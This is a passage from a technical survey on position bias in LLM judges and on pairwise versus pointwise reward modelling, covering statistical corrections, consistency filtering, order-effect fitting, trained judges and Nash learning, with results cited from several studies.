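Log-odds are also harder to obtain than verdicts. A single verdict amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds, so the developer must either read the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" from its output or ask the same question many times. If the developer asks 20 times in each order, the better response in the example has about a 38% chance of winning all 20 comparisons in which it is shown first. The estimated log-odds are then infinite again. Adding half a win to each side gives 3.7 instead, but this estimate depends heavily on the choice of one half.

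Reading probabilities from the output has a similar weakness near certainty. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, so a tiny error can move the average log-odds by more than 1. Averaging the probabilities instead distorts the scale but is much less sensitive to these errors. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final letter also depends on that particular reasoning, so the developer would have to sample the reasoning several times to learn how often the judge prefers each response.

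### Longer lists and option labels

A long list of K options has too many orders to try them all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, use K rotations instead. For three options, these are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each option appears once in every position. They average each option's log probability over the rotations, then convert the averages into probabilities that sum to 1.

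If option i has a log-score of c_i + b_j in position j, its total over the three rotations is 3c_i + b_1 + b_2 + b_3. The sum of position bonuses is the same for every option, so it cancels when options are compared. With two options, adding the scores over rotations is equivalent to averaging log-odds over both orders.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on eleven language models that sorted banking queries and newsgroup posts into 20 categories. Before averaging over rotations, reversing the list of categories changed about 33% of answers on each task. After averaging, reversing the list changed 14% of answers on banking queries and 18% on newsgroup posts, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points respectively.

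Under the additive formula, reversal would have changed no answers, so the remaining changes show that the formula is only approximate, possibly because rotation keeps most neighbours together. Option B comes immediately after A in two of the three rotations above, but immediately before A in two of the three rotations of the reversed list. The model processes the options together, so an option's score can depend on its neighbours as well as its position.

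On a task with two options, swap-averaging cut the share of answers that changed on reversal from 18% to zero. It had to, because the two rotations are the only possible orders, so reversing the list produces the same two prompts. Accuracy rose for only three of the seven models whose accuracy changed. Perfect consistency after swap-averaging therefore isn't evidence that the judge's preferences are right. Always showing two responses in alphabetical order would also make the result independent of the original order, but the judge would still have its full preference for one slot.

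Running all K rotations takes K passes through the model, although the text before the options can be processed once and reused. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried stopping once one option was far enough ahead. In two of four tests, this took an average of 9 of 20 and 11 of 18 rotations, and they could bound the rate of disagreement with the full set below 1%. They could not establish that bound in the other two tests.

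A cheaper correction needs only one order. The developer estimates how much probability the judge gives each label on average and divides it out:

corrected probability ∝ p / q^α.

Here p is the judge's probability for a label on the current item, q is its average probability for that label over many items, and α controls the strength of the correction. For example, with α = 1, if the judge gives the label "A" an average probability of 70%, the correction lowers a 60% probability for A on one pair to 39%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used α = 0.75. Adding this correction to rotation raised accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% on banking queries and from 66.8% to 67.5% on newsgroup posts.

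When a judge compares responses, dividing by an average probability can remove too little of the order effect. Suppose b = 2, every pair has a gap of 3, and the better response comes first half the time. The judge picks the first response with an average probability of 63%, so the correction with α = 1 subtracts only 0.54 from that response's log-odds instead of 2. Averaging the log-odds over pairs would give exactly 2, because the gaps cancel when the order is random.

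The correction can also remove real preferences. Suppose the judge has no order effect, every gap is 2, and the better response comes first 75% of the time. The average probability for the first slot is then 69%, so the correction would wrongly subtract 0.80 from the log-odds of every first response. Label calibration is therefore safest when the developer has randomised the order.

### Keeping only pairs with matching verdicts

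Consistency filtering means judging each pair in both orders and discarding the pair if the verdicts contradict each other. Unlike averaging log-odds, it needs only one verdict per order.

Suppose the two verdicts are independent and the order effect is additive. The probabilities that response i or response j wins both times are

i wins twice = σ(Δ + b) × σ(Δ − b),
j wins twice = σ(−Δ − b) × σ(−Δ + b).

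Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the odds of i over j among the surviving pairs are

e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ).

The surviving labels therefore have log-odds of 2Δ, whatever the value of b. Filtering removes the order effect completely, even if b varies between pairs, but doubles every reward gap. The doubling happens even for a judge without an order effect, because two independent verdicts that agree are stronger evidence than one.

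The doubled gaps still satisfy the chain rule, so a Bradley–Terry model can fit them exactly. The developer can then halve the fitted rewards to return to the original scale. Otherwise, a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point would have only half its intended strength. Mixing filtered machine labels with single human labels would also give the reward model gaps on two different scales.

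Filtering keeps some pairs far more often than others. The table shows what happens when b = 2.

| True gap | Pairs that survive | Survivors that favour the better response | Information about the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 88% | 51% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.8% | 4% |

If a dataset starts with equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0, 1 and 3, pairs with a gap of 3 make up 59% of the pairs that survive filtering, and pairs with a gap of 0 only 17%. This selection does not distort the fit if the reward model can represent the doubled gaps exactly. A misspecified model's rewards depend on which pairs appear in the data, so removing most of the close pairs can change them.

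The last column compares filtering with using both verdicts when b is already known. Filtering loses no information on evenly matched pairs, because the discarded contradictions don't indicate which response is slightly better. When one response is clearly better, filtering still identifies it but makes the size of the gap hard to estimate. Almost all the remaining verdicts favour the better response whether the gap is 3 or 4, and the rate of contradictions would help to tell the two apart.

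### When the judge makes the same mistake twice

The derivation assumes independent verdicts, but a deterministic judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. The randomness then comes from the judge's errors on particular pairs of responses, and its error on a given pair may be similar in both orders.

In the extreme case, the judge adds the same error to the reward gap in both orders. A pair survives only if the gap plus the error is larger in magnitude than b. If the error follows a logistic distribution and b is positive or zero, the survivors' log-odds are

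ln[σ(Δ − b) / σ(−Δ − b)].

For a true gap of 1, this gives 1.00 when b = 0, 1.43 when b = 1 and 1.74 when b = 2, and it approaches 2 as b grows. Filtering therefore no longer removes all of b's influence, and halving the fitted rewards would make most of them too small.

A judge of this type would never choose the disfavoured slot in both orders, because the shared error cancels when the responses swap places. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this pattern in the BayesJudge experiment, where nearly all its contradictory verdicts favoured the second slot. A developer can look for shared errors by rewording the prompt and checking whether the judge's mistakes on a pair recur. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 would not help.

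### Recording a contradiction as a tie

A developer can count contradictory verdicts as half a win for each response instead of discarding them. This gives the same expected result as averaging the two probabilities, whether or not the verdicts are independent. In the example with b = 2 and a true gap of 1, the better response scores 61%.

Under the tie rule, a response's lead over an even split equals its lead under filtering multiplied by the share of pairs that survive the filter. With b = 2 and a gap of 1, 29% of pairs survive and 88% of those favour the better response, so its score under the tie rule is 50% + 0.29 × 38% = 61%. The tie rule keeps every pair, but it treats the contradictory verdicts in the other 71% as evidence that the responses are equally good.

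*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can weaken a real preference. The study tested whether LLM judges favour answers from their own model family, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, producing 9,312 judgments.

The judges chose different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, and the researchers scored these as ties. On average, each family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three over all pairs, and 21.1 points more over consistent pairs alone.

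If every judge had been equally consistent, the tie rule would have reduced 21.1 points to about 9.4. The difference fell further because the judges contributed unevenly to the consistent pairs, with Qwen supplying many more than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues therefore warn against treating 21.1 as a corrected estimate. That figure would probably be too high even with an equal mix of judges, because filtering makes preferences look stronger than they are in single verdicts.

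Gemma changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs, far too often for random variation alone to explain. Without an order effect, two independent verdicts contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better response. This probability is at most 50%. Awuni and colleagues calculate that a judge that ignored content would need to choose the first slot 88% of the time to match Gemma's rate. That 88% corresponds to b = 2, the value in the example above.

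Their experiment also shows a bias that swapping cannot remove, because a judge that favors text from its own family does so in either position. All four families received extra support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

### Fitting the order effect

A developer who records the display order can estimate b instead of trying to cancel it. The loss for training a reward model becomes

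loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + b) if the chosen response came first,
loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − b) if it came second.

If b = 2 and the two rewards are equal, the gradient that widens the reward gap is 0.12 when the response in the first slot wins and 0.88 when the response in the second slot wins, so the model learns much more from a response that wins in spite of its position.

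When each item has its own free reward, b can be separated from the rewards only if the data contain a loop of the kind described earlier, such as a pair judged in both orders. Cai and colleagues also prove that fewer comparisons can be enough when the rewards depend on only a few known characteristics of the items.

By the same reasoning, a reward model that shares weights across many texts can often separate b from the rewards even if every pair appears only once. This requires that no weighted combination of the text features predicts the display order exactly. Randomising the order makes exact prediction very unlikely in a large dataset, provided the reward model is not flexible enough to memorise each pair. The condition fails if one language model's answers always come first and their style predicts the order.

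If b is known to be 2, a verdict on an evenly matched pair in an unrecorded random order carries only 42% as much information about the reward gap as a verdict whose order the developer records. Judging each pair in both orders recovers the lost information but takes two judgments per pair. Recording the order and fitting b recovers it with one, so the same number of judgments covers twice as many pairs. With b = 0.5, the unrecorded order loses only 6% of the information, so neither correction helps much on close pairs.

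Unlike averaging log-odds, fitting one b for each judge assumes that the judge's order effect is roughly constant. In simulations, Cai and colleagues let b vary between pairs around each judge's average. As the standard deviation within each judge rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimated average rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Ignoring order gave an error of 0.68. A single b can therefore be a useful approximation even when the order effect varies somewhat. But the variation was random and unrelated to the responses' quality, so the simulations do not cover a judge that gives long answers a larger first-slot bonus.

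### Combining many judges with a few people

DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method, fits order effects as one part of a larger model. Removing an order effect reveals only what the judge prefers, which may differ from what people prefer.

The method gives each judge its own b and a score for every item. It assumes that the judges largely share one set of scores, which some follow more strongly than others, and that their disagreements fall into a limited number of patterns. It then uses a small set of human comparisons to adjust the shared scores. With 20 items, human comparisons alone would have to determine 19 independent score differences. If human preferences follow the judges' shared scores, the comparisons need to determine only one number, the scale of those scores.

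If people and judges disagree, relying on the shared scores creates an error that more human labels cannot remove. One version of DIAL therefore sets the judges' weight by approximating how well each setting would predict human comparisons left out of the fit. Human choices can then change the shared scores as well as their scale.

In simulations with ten items where people did follow the shared scores, fixing those scores first and then setting their scale raised the rank correlation with the true ranking from 0.75 for human data alone to 0.98, with at most 200 human comparisons. When human preferences also depended on a pattern the judges disagreed on, this version stopped improving with more human labels, but a version that included the pattern kept improving.

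Cai and colleagues then tested DIAL with 21 judges, 18 open-weight and three commercial. The judges compared answers from 20 language models on Chatbot Arena, six on MT-Bench and five on PandaLM, with each pair presented in both orders. The order effects differed in size and direction between judges and broadly tracked how often each judge changed its verdict after a swap.

On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's rankings agreed well with human votes held back for testing, even when it used few human labels. A fit to human votes alone needed 800 labels to produce finite scores in every random split, because a language model that wins every comparison in a small sample has no finite best-fitting score. Most of DIAL's advantage seems to come from the judges' order-corrected consensus rather than from its particular use of human labels. A simpler method that adjusted the same consensus to fit a human ranking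 stayed within 0.013 of DIAL's rank correlation wherever Cai and colleagues could apply it.

They also added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90% of the time, regardless of content. Fits that included b remained stable, while fits without it got worse. The model with b could account for the added judges' choices through their order effects.

The judges' overall consensus scores fitted human preferences poorly on the 828 Chatbot Arena records with non-English prompts, and refitting the scores to those records largely solved the problem. All these tests score whole language models, each with many comparisons, so they don't measure how well the same correction would work for a reward model that must score new responses. Cai and colleagues also left out ties, which made up about 7% of judgments on Chatbot Arena and 11% on PandaLM, and a judge might declare ties more often in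 one order than in the other.

### What remains after correcting for order

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether order corrections help when the judge also prefers elaborate answers. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements. In each set, five answers contained only true statements, and about half had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. Fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders.

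The table shows the share of the five best answers that appeared in the top five of a standard Bradley–Terry fit, and the share after an adjustment for elaboration.

| Judge | Order effect | Taste for elaboration | Standard fit | Adjusted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
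| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Claude Sonnet and Opus had large order effects but found all five of the best answers, although Opus judged only one set. Llama had a small order effect but missed half of the best answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the order effects mostly cancelled out, but the preference for elaborate answers did not. Claude Haiku's order effect was almost zero here but very large on the news summaries in BayesJudge.

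For the five judges that most clearly favored elaboration, taking a majority vote over the two orders left the share of best answers found at 0.61. The standard fit already used both orders, so the vote had little order effect left to remove. Adjusting for elaboration raised the share to 0.85.

This adjustment can easily go wrong because comparisons alone cannot distinguish a preference for elaborate answers from a real difference in quality. It assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average, which was true by design in these sets. Among the real summaries in SummEval, longer ones tended to have higher human ratings, and adjusting for length reduced the share of best summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43.

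Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy similar to swapping. They write the same content in a short and an elaborate form and require the fit to give both the same quality. Comparing the two forms then measures the taste for elaboration directly, just as showing the same pair in both orders measures b. The developer must control how the answers are written and be sure that the extra words add nothing useful.

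When rewriting is impractical, a few trusted labels can show whether the adjustment helps. Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied the adjustment only if it agreed with these labels at least as well as the standard fit did. With 40 trusted labels per set, this test led them to apply it in 59% of cases where elaboration was misleading and in none where elaboration reflected real quality. The test was conservative, so it missed many cases where the adjustment would have helped.

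### Training judges to agree across orders

The methods above leave the judge unchanged. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges to reason before choosing, with a reward of 1 only if the judge picked the correct response in both orders.

The joint reward discourages always picking the same position more than ordinary accuracy does. In a balanced dataset, a judge that always picks the first response is correct half the time, the same as one that guesses at random. Under the joint reward, which requires a correct choice in both orders, the first judge scores 0 and the guesser scores 25%. Requiring correctness also prevents a judge from scoring perfectly by always choosing the longer response, which it could do if it were rewarded only for making the same choice in both orders.

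Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses with known winners. For ordinary chat prompts, they generated the worse response from an altered version of the instruction. For mathematics problems, they used a response with the wrong answer. The table compares their judges with the original Llama models and with EvalPlanner, an earlier method trained on the same pairs. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge gets credit only if it is correct in both orders. PPE Preference measures agreement with human choices when the judge sees each pair in a single random order.

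| Judge | JudgeBench, both orders | FollowBenchEval, both orders | PPE Preference, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 30.2% | 56.4% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 30.2% | 45.3% | 55.5% |
| J1 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6% | 52.2% | 65.9% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| J1 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% |

J1 clearly improved the scores that require correct verdicts in both orders. However, these scores rise whether a judge becomes more accurate or less sensitive to order, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The comparison with EvalPlanner doesn't isolate the effect of the joint reward either, because the two methods also used different training algorithms. For the larger model, agreement with human preferences rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%.

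Training on known winners is also less useful for answers of almost equal quality, where order effects matter most, because there may be no reliable correct choice to reward. A judge can learn to give the same verdict in both orders when one answer has a clear mistake but still choose by position when the answers are close, so developers need to measure b separately on close pairs.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages to follow a rubric, resist biases such as position and length, and give compatible results when scoring responses individually and when comparing them. The paper reports better agreement and F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections, in several settings, and reductions in some of the targeted biases.

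Researchers could compare these corrections by training a reward model with each one, using the same judge and the same number of judgments. Average reward margins would be a misleading measure of success, because filtering would roughly double them if the verdicts were independent, while the tie rule would shrink them. It would be fairer to rescale each model's rewards to fit a small set of human choices, then measure how well the model predicts new choices, separately for close and clear pairs.

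## Should a judge score responses separately or see them together?

If a judge scores one response at a time, display order and competing responses cannot affect the score, because the judge sees neither. Reading two responses together can help the judge notice a difference it would miss in either one alone, but can also lead it to give more weight to tone or polish. In experiments, separate scoring works better for some kinds of pair and joint reading for others.

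### Reading one response or two

The usual pointwise reward model computes its reward with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the language model's final internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

A joint-input judge reads both responses in one prompt, so its assessment of one can depend on the other. PairRM, a small model from Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin's *LLM-Blender* (2023), takes the prompt and both responses as a single text and scores each response, so a response's score can change when it is paired with a different opponent.

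Munos and colleagues built both designs from the same 3-billion-parameter language model and trained them on the same 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The reward model took one summary as input and produced a number. The joint-input model compared two summaries, and a logistic function turned one of its outputs into a probability that one was better than the other. At their best, the joint-input model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%.

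Generative pairwise reward models write text before they decide. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one for creative writing. It reads a request and two responses, writes principles for judging responses to that request, critiques the two responses and then scores each from 0 to 10.

None of these joint designs guarantees the same preference in both orders. A developer can build that guarantee into the model. Let f(i, j) be the log-odds the model gives to i when i comes first. The symmetric version is

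s(i, j) = ½[f(i, j) − f(j, i)].

Swapping i and j only changes the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. This is the earlier average of the log-odds over both orders, built into the model so that the developer can also use it during training.

A symmetric model can still break the chain rule. Yifan Zhang and colleagues describe a family of such models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024). In its simplest form, each response gets two numbers instead of one, and

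log-odds of i over j = i₁j₂ − i₂j₁.

Suppose a model reads each response separately, gives response i two numbers, i₁ and i₂, and uses i₁j₂ − i₂j₁ as the log-odds that i beats j. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to i₁ − j₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values can produce a cycle, which Bradley–Terry cannot represent. If a is (1, 0), b is (−0.5, 0.87) and c is (−0.5, −0.87), then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each about 70% of the time. A developer can therefore drop the Bradley–Terry assumption without showing the model two responses at once.

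### What a single score can hold

Because a scalar head gives a response the same reward in every comparison, it cannot express a context effect when it makes a prediction.

Judges that read several responses together show such effects. In the replacement test from *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a 70B Llama 3 model reversed its ranking of the two unchanged responses in 7.1% of cases when the third response came last and 13.5% when it came first. These figures include random reversals.

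However, a scalar head can learn a context effect from its training labels, as in the earlier example of bulleted answers that usually came first. Seeing two answers together can also bias a judge's labels. Suppose a judge would score an assertive answer and a plain one equally if it read each alone, but picks the assertive one 69% of the time when it sees both. A reward model trained on those choices learns a bonus of ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 for assertive wording.

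A joint-input model trained on the same labels would learn the same preference. It could also learn that the preference depends on the other response in the comparison. This would make it a more accurate model of the judge, but would not make the preference more desirable.

### When comparison magnifies style

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* provides the main evidence for scoring responses separately. It tested Llama models (3B and 70B) and Qwen models (3B and 72B) as judges on the human-labeled part of MT-Bench, which has 1,689 first-turn responses. The researchers recorded which response each judge preferred, then had another language model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts.

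| Judge | Preference reversed, separate scores | Preference reversed, pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The researchers combined the pairwise probabilities from both display orders, so a constant order effect does not explain the difference. The difference was similar for all three styles and for small and large judges.

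These reversals can fit the Bradley–Terry model, as any fixed preference can. The experiment shows that scoring responses separately and comparing them together can give different results for the same texts, just as people's preferences can reverse between separate and joint evaluation.

The experiment would be more convincing with a neutral rewrite as a control, because any rewriting may change clarity as well as style, and some judges would change their choice after a plain paraphrase. A second test avoids part of this problem by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check. When both responses followed all the rules, separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, even though their instructions allowed ties.

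A score that rarely changes can still be inaccurate. In the same paper's test of model rankings, making the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive moved them up considerably under pairwise judging and less under separate scoring. But separate scoring had placed GPT-4 among the low-ranked models, although the people who labelled MT-Bench preferred it to the other five models.

### When comparison helps

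*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested both designs on 2,985 RewardBench pairs and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human annotators agreed. GPT-4o chose the correct response on 88.0% of RewardBench pairs when it scored the responses separately and 90.5% when it compared them directly. Three smaller judges did better on RewardBench with separate scores.

The table compares separate scoring with prompting the judge to score both responses together. The judges did not write out their reasoning, and the researchers averaged the joint scores over both response orders. The types of pairs may partly explain the results. Many "Chat Hard" pairs contrast a correct response with one that looks good but does not follow the instruction, while the "Reasoning" pairs test mathematics and code.

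| Judge | Chat Hard, separate | Chat Hard, together | Reasoning, separate | Reasoning, together | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 80.2% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

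Reading the responses together lowered every judge's accuracy on Chat Hard by 9 to 14 points, which agrees with the finding that judges give more weight to style when they compare responses. On Reasoning, it raised accuracy for three of the four judges, possibly because different results show that at least one solution contains an error, which a judge might miss when reading a single solution.

The form of the question also affects accuracy. When GPT-4o named the better response instead of scoring both, its accuracy on Chat Hard was 79.4%, about the same as with separate scores. The smaller judges' accuracy did not recover with this change. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the differences may be larger or smaller in newer models.

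### Unstable winners and noisy scores

Yagubyan argues that pairwise judges can name a winner even when their own scores for the two responses barely differ. He had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly compare 29 closely matched pairs of responses and also score each response 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one, and for each judge the figure exceeded 20% on eight pairs. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

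However, separate scores were not more reliable on these pairs. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If scores are normally distributed and the two responses' averages differ by 0.19 to 0.36, scoring each response once would identify the one with the higher average only 59% to 66% of the time. A single pairwise verdict matched the most common verdict about 86% of the time.

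Yagubyan also found no significant overall difference between the two language models' scores across all 29 tasks. That test could miss real differences on individual tasks if each model won about half of them. The experiment shows that judges are unstable on close pairs, but not that their pairwise preferences lack support in their scores.

Repeating the judgment helps with either method. On average, it took 11 verdicts for the majority to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the rate of differing verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

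### Ties and calibration

Separate scores often tie because judges use few of the available values. On a 9-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores for two RewardBench responses were equal on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. The judge's probabilities for the other scores can break these ties. For example, a response with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 averages 8.4, while one with a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9 averages 8.1. Among the tied pairs, comparing averages picked the correct response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

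Averages also made GPT-4o's preferences better calibrated, so its stated confidence matched human choices more closely. The mean squared error against human preferences on MT-Bench fell from 0.145 to 0.097. Asking judges to reason before scoring often removed this benefit, because they then gave almost all the probability to one score.

A score difference is not yet a reward gap in log-odds. The developer can use

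log-odds = k(score of i − score of j)

and estimate k from a small set of human choices. If people choose the response with a one-point lead 73% of the time, k is 1. If they choose it 88% of the time, k is 2.

Pairwise judges give a choice probability directly, but that probability reflects the judge's preferences and may be closer to 0 or 1 than it would be for people. Pairwise judges also need a rule for ties. If a judge must choose between two equally good responses and usually picks the more assertive one, the reward model learns a preference for assertiveness that recording a tie would have kept out of the data.

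### The order of a rubric

A judge that scores one response at a time doesn't see the other response, but its prompt can still list the score options in a particular order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. Six open-weight judges scored 2,816 items from four datasets, with the score options in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time.

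| Judge | First option chosen | Last option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

These figures are for news summaries. As with the order of responses, the direction of the effect depended on the judge.

A judge's preference for one position in the rubric can change reward gaps. Suppose a judge is evenly divided between a 4 and a 5 for response i, and certain that response j deserves a 3, so the average scores are 4.5 and 3. If 5 comes last in the rubric and the last option gains 1 in log-odds, the judge gives i a 5 in 73% of cases, which raises its average to 4.73. Response j stays at 3, so the gap grows from 1.5 to 1.73.

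This distortion becomes part of each response's score if the rubric order is fixed, and acts as noise if the order is random. But if the judge scores one response with a rubric listed from 1 to 5 and the other with a rubric listed from 5 to 1, the gap between their scores partly reflects the rubric order.

The order of the criteria within a prompt also affected the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues moved criteria such as coherence and relevance to different places in the list and found a significant change in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest change in a criterion's average score was 0.80 points on a 5-point scale.

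Ranking four responses to the same prompt by scores from one fixed option order, rather than by averages over the ten orders, changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain part of this difference. With a fixed order and a temperature of 0, a judge gives nearly the same whole number each time, so several responses can share first place. Averaging over different orders breaks those ties even if order has little effect on the judge.

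Averaging over a few orders is a practical remedy. Ten orders improved the judge's agreement with people; three gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the measured effect by about a third.

### Turning comparisons into a training signal

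Reinforcement learning can use a scalar reward directly, whereas a pairwise judgment requires another response to compare against. The choice of that response affects both the result and the number of judgments needed. The table gives this number for 16 responses to one prompt.

| Method | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 16 | – |
| Compare each with one of the 16 | 15 | 30 |
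| Knockout tournament | 15 | 30 |
| Compare every pair | 120 | 240 |

The difference in compute is larger than the difference in the number of judgments, because a scalar head processes each response once and generates no text, while a generative judge reads two responses and may write a long critique every time.

Comparing every pair gives each response a win rate against the other 15. A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons, but it finds only a winner, and the winner can depend on the draw. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, whichever response skips the first match beats the winner of the other two.

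Another option is to compare each response with a fixed reference set and use its average win rate as the reward. This signal weakens as the language model improves. A response with a reward gap of 4 over a reference wins 98.2% of the time, and one with a gap of 5 wins 99.3%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. If the two responses were compared directly, the better one would win 73% of the time.

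In Jia and colleagues' method, the language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the training program picks one at random as the reference. The pairwise reward model compares the others with it, and a response earns +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. The program discards prompts on which at least 13 of the 16 results are the same, since comparisons with a reference that almost always wins or loses give little information about the other responses.

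Over many groups, this rewards each response according to its win rate against the language model's current output. A response that wins 60% of the time earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The opponents improve as the language model does, unlike a fixed set.

An order effect can weaken this signal. Suppose one response's reward is 1 above the reference's and another's is 1 below. Without an order effect, they beat the reference 73% and 27% of the time, a difference of 46 points. If both always appear in a slot that adds 2 to their log-odds, they win 95% and 73% of the time, a difference of 22 points. Averaging the win rates over both orders would not restore the 46-point difference.

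### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues go further and train the language model without a scalar reward model. They treat training as a game in which two language models respond to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a preference model chooses its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a language model that wins at least half the time on average against every possible opponent.

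In the earlier example, *a* beats both *b* and *c*, but a Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks *b* first. A policy can win at least half the time against any opponent by always producing *a*, so the equilibrium is *a*.

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture. In Munos and colleagues' example of three groups of people, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2. When the groups are the same size, the equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. If the group that prefers y2 to y1 shrinks from 33.3% to 30%, and the others grow equally, the mixture becomes 35% y1, 35% y2 and 30% y3. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward would instead produce y1 every time.

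In practice, the game includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent between the current and original models. At each step it makes

new probability of y ∝ opponent's probability of y × e^(η × probability that y beats the opponent),

where η controls the size of the step. If the penalty has strength τ, the result after T steps is within 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The latest version approaches the equilibrium on its own, so the developer doesn't need to store an average of many earlier versions. This proof assumes exact probabilities for all responses, while large language models need an approximation based on samples.

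They tested the approximation on text summarisation, with a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained on a scalar reward, and 59.2% against a model that had trained only against its current self. A model trained against the fixed original version won 14.8% of comparisons against the scalar-reward model. It beat the original in 94.3% of comparisons, while the scalar-reward model, which hadn't trained against the original, beat it in 99.0%.

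Munos and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that Nash learning is better, because the preference and reward models differed in quality and they did not tune every method separately. The theory also assumes that swapping two responses gives complementary probabilities, but their network, which takes both responses as input together, does not guarantee this. Unlike a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward, the preference model should not depend on which pairs the developer sampled, provided it has enough data and a flexible enough network.

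Nash learning removes the assumption that each response has a single score, but it doesn't remove biases in the comparisons. If the preference model favours assertive answers whenever quality is equal, the trained policy will favour them too.

### Position bias during pairwise training

*Writing-Zero* shows that a pairwise reward model can develop an order effect during training. Jia and colleagues began with examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and trained their model on each pair in both orders. Although these examples were balanced, the model came to favour the second response.

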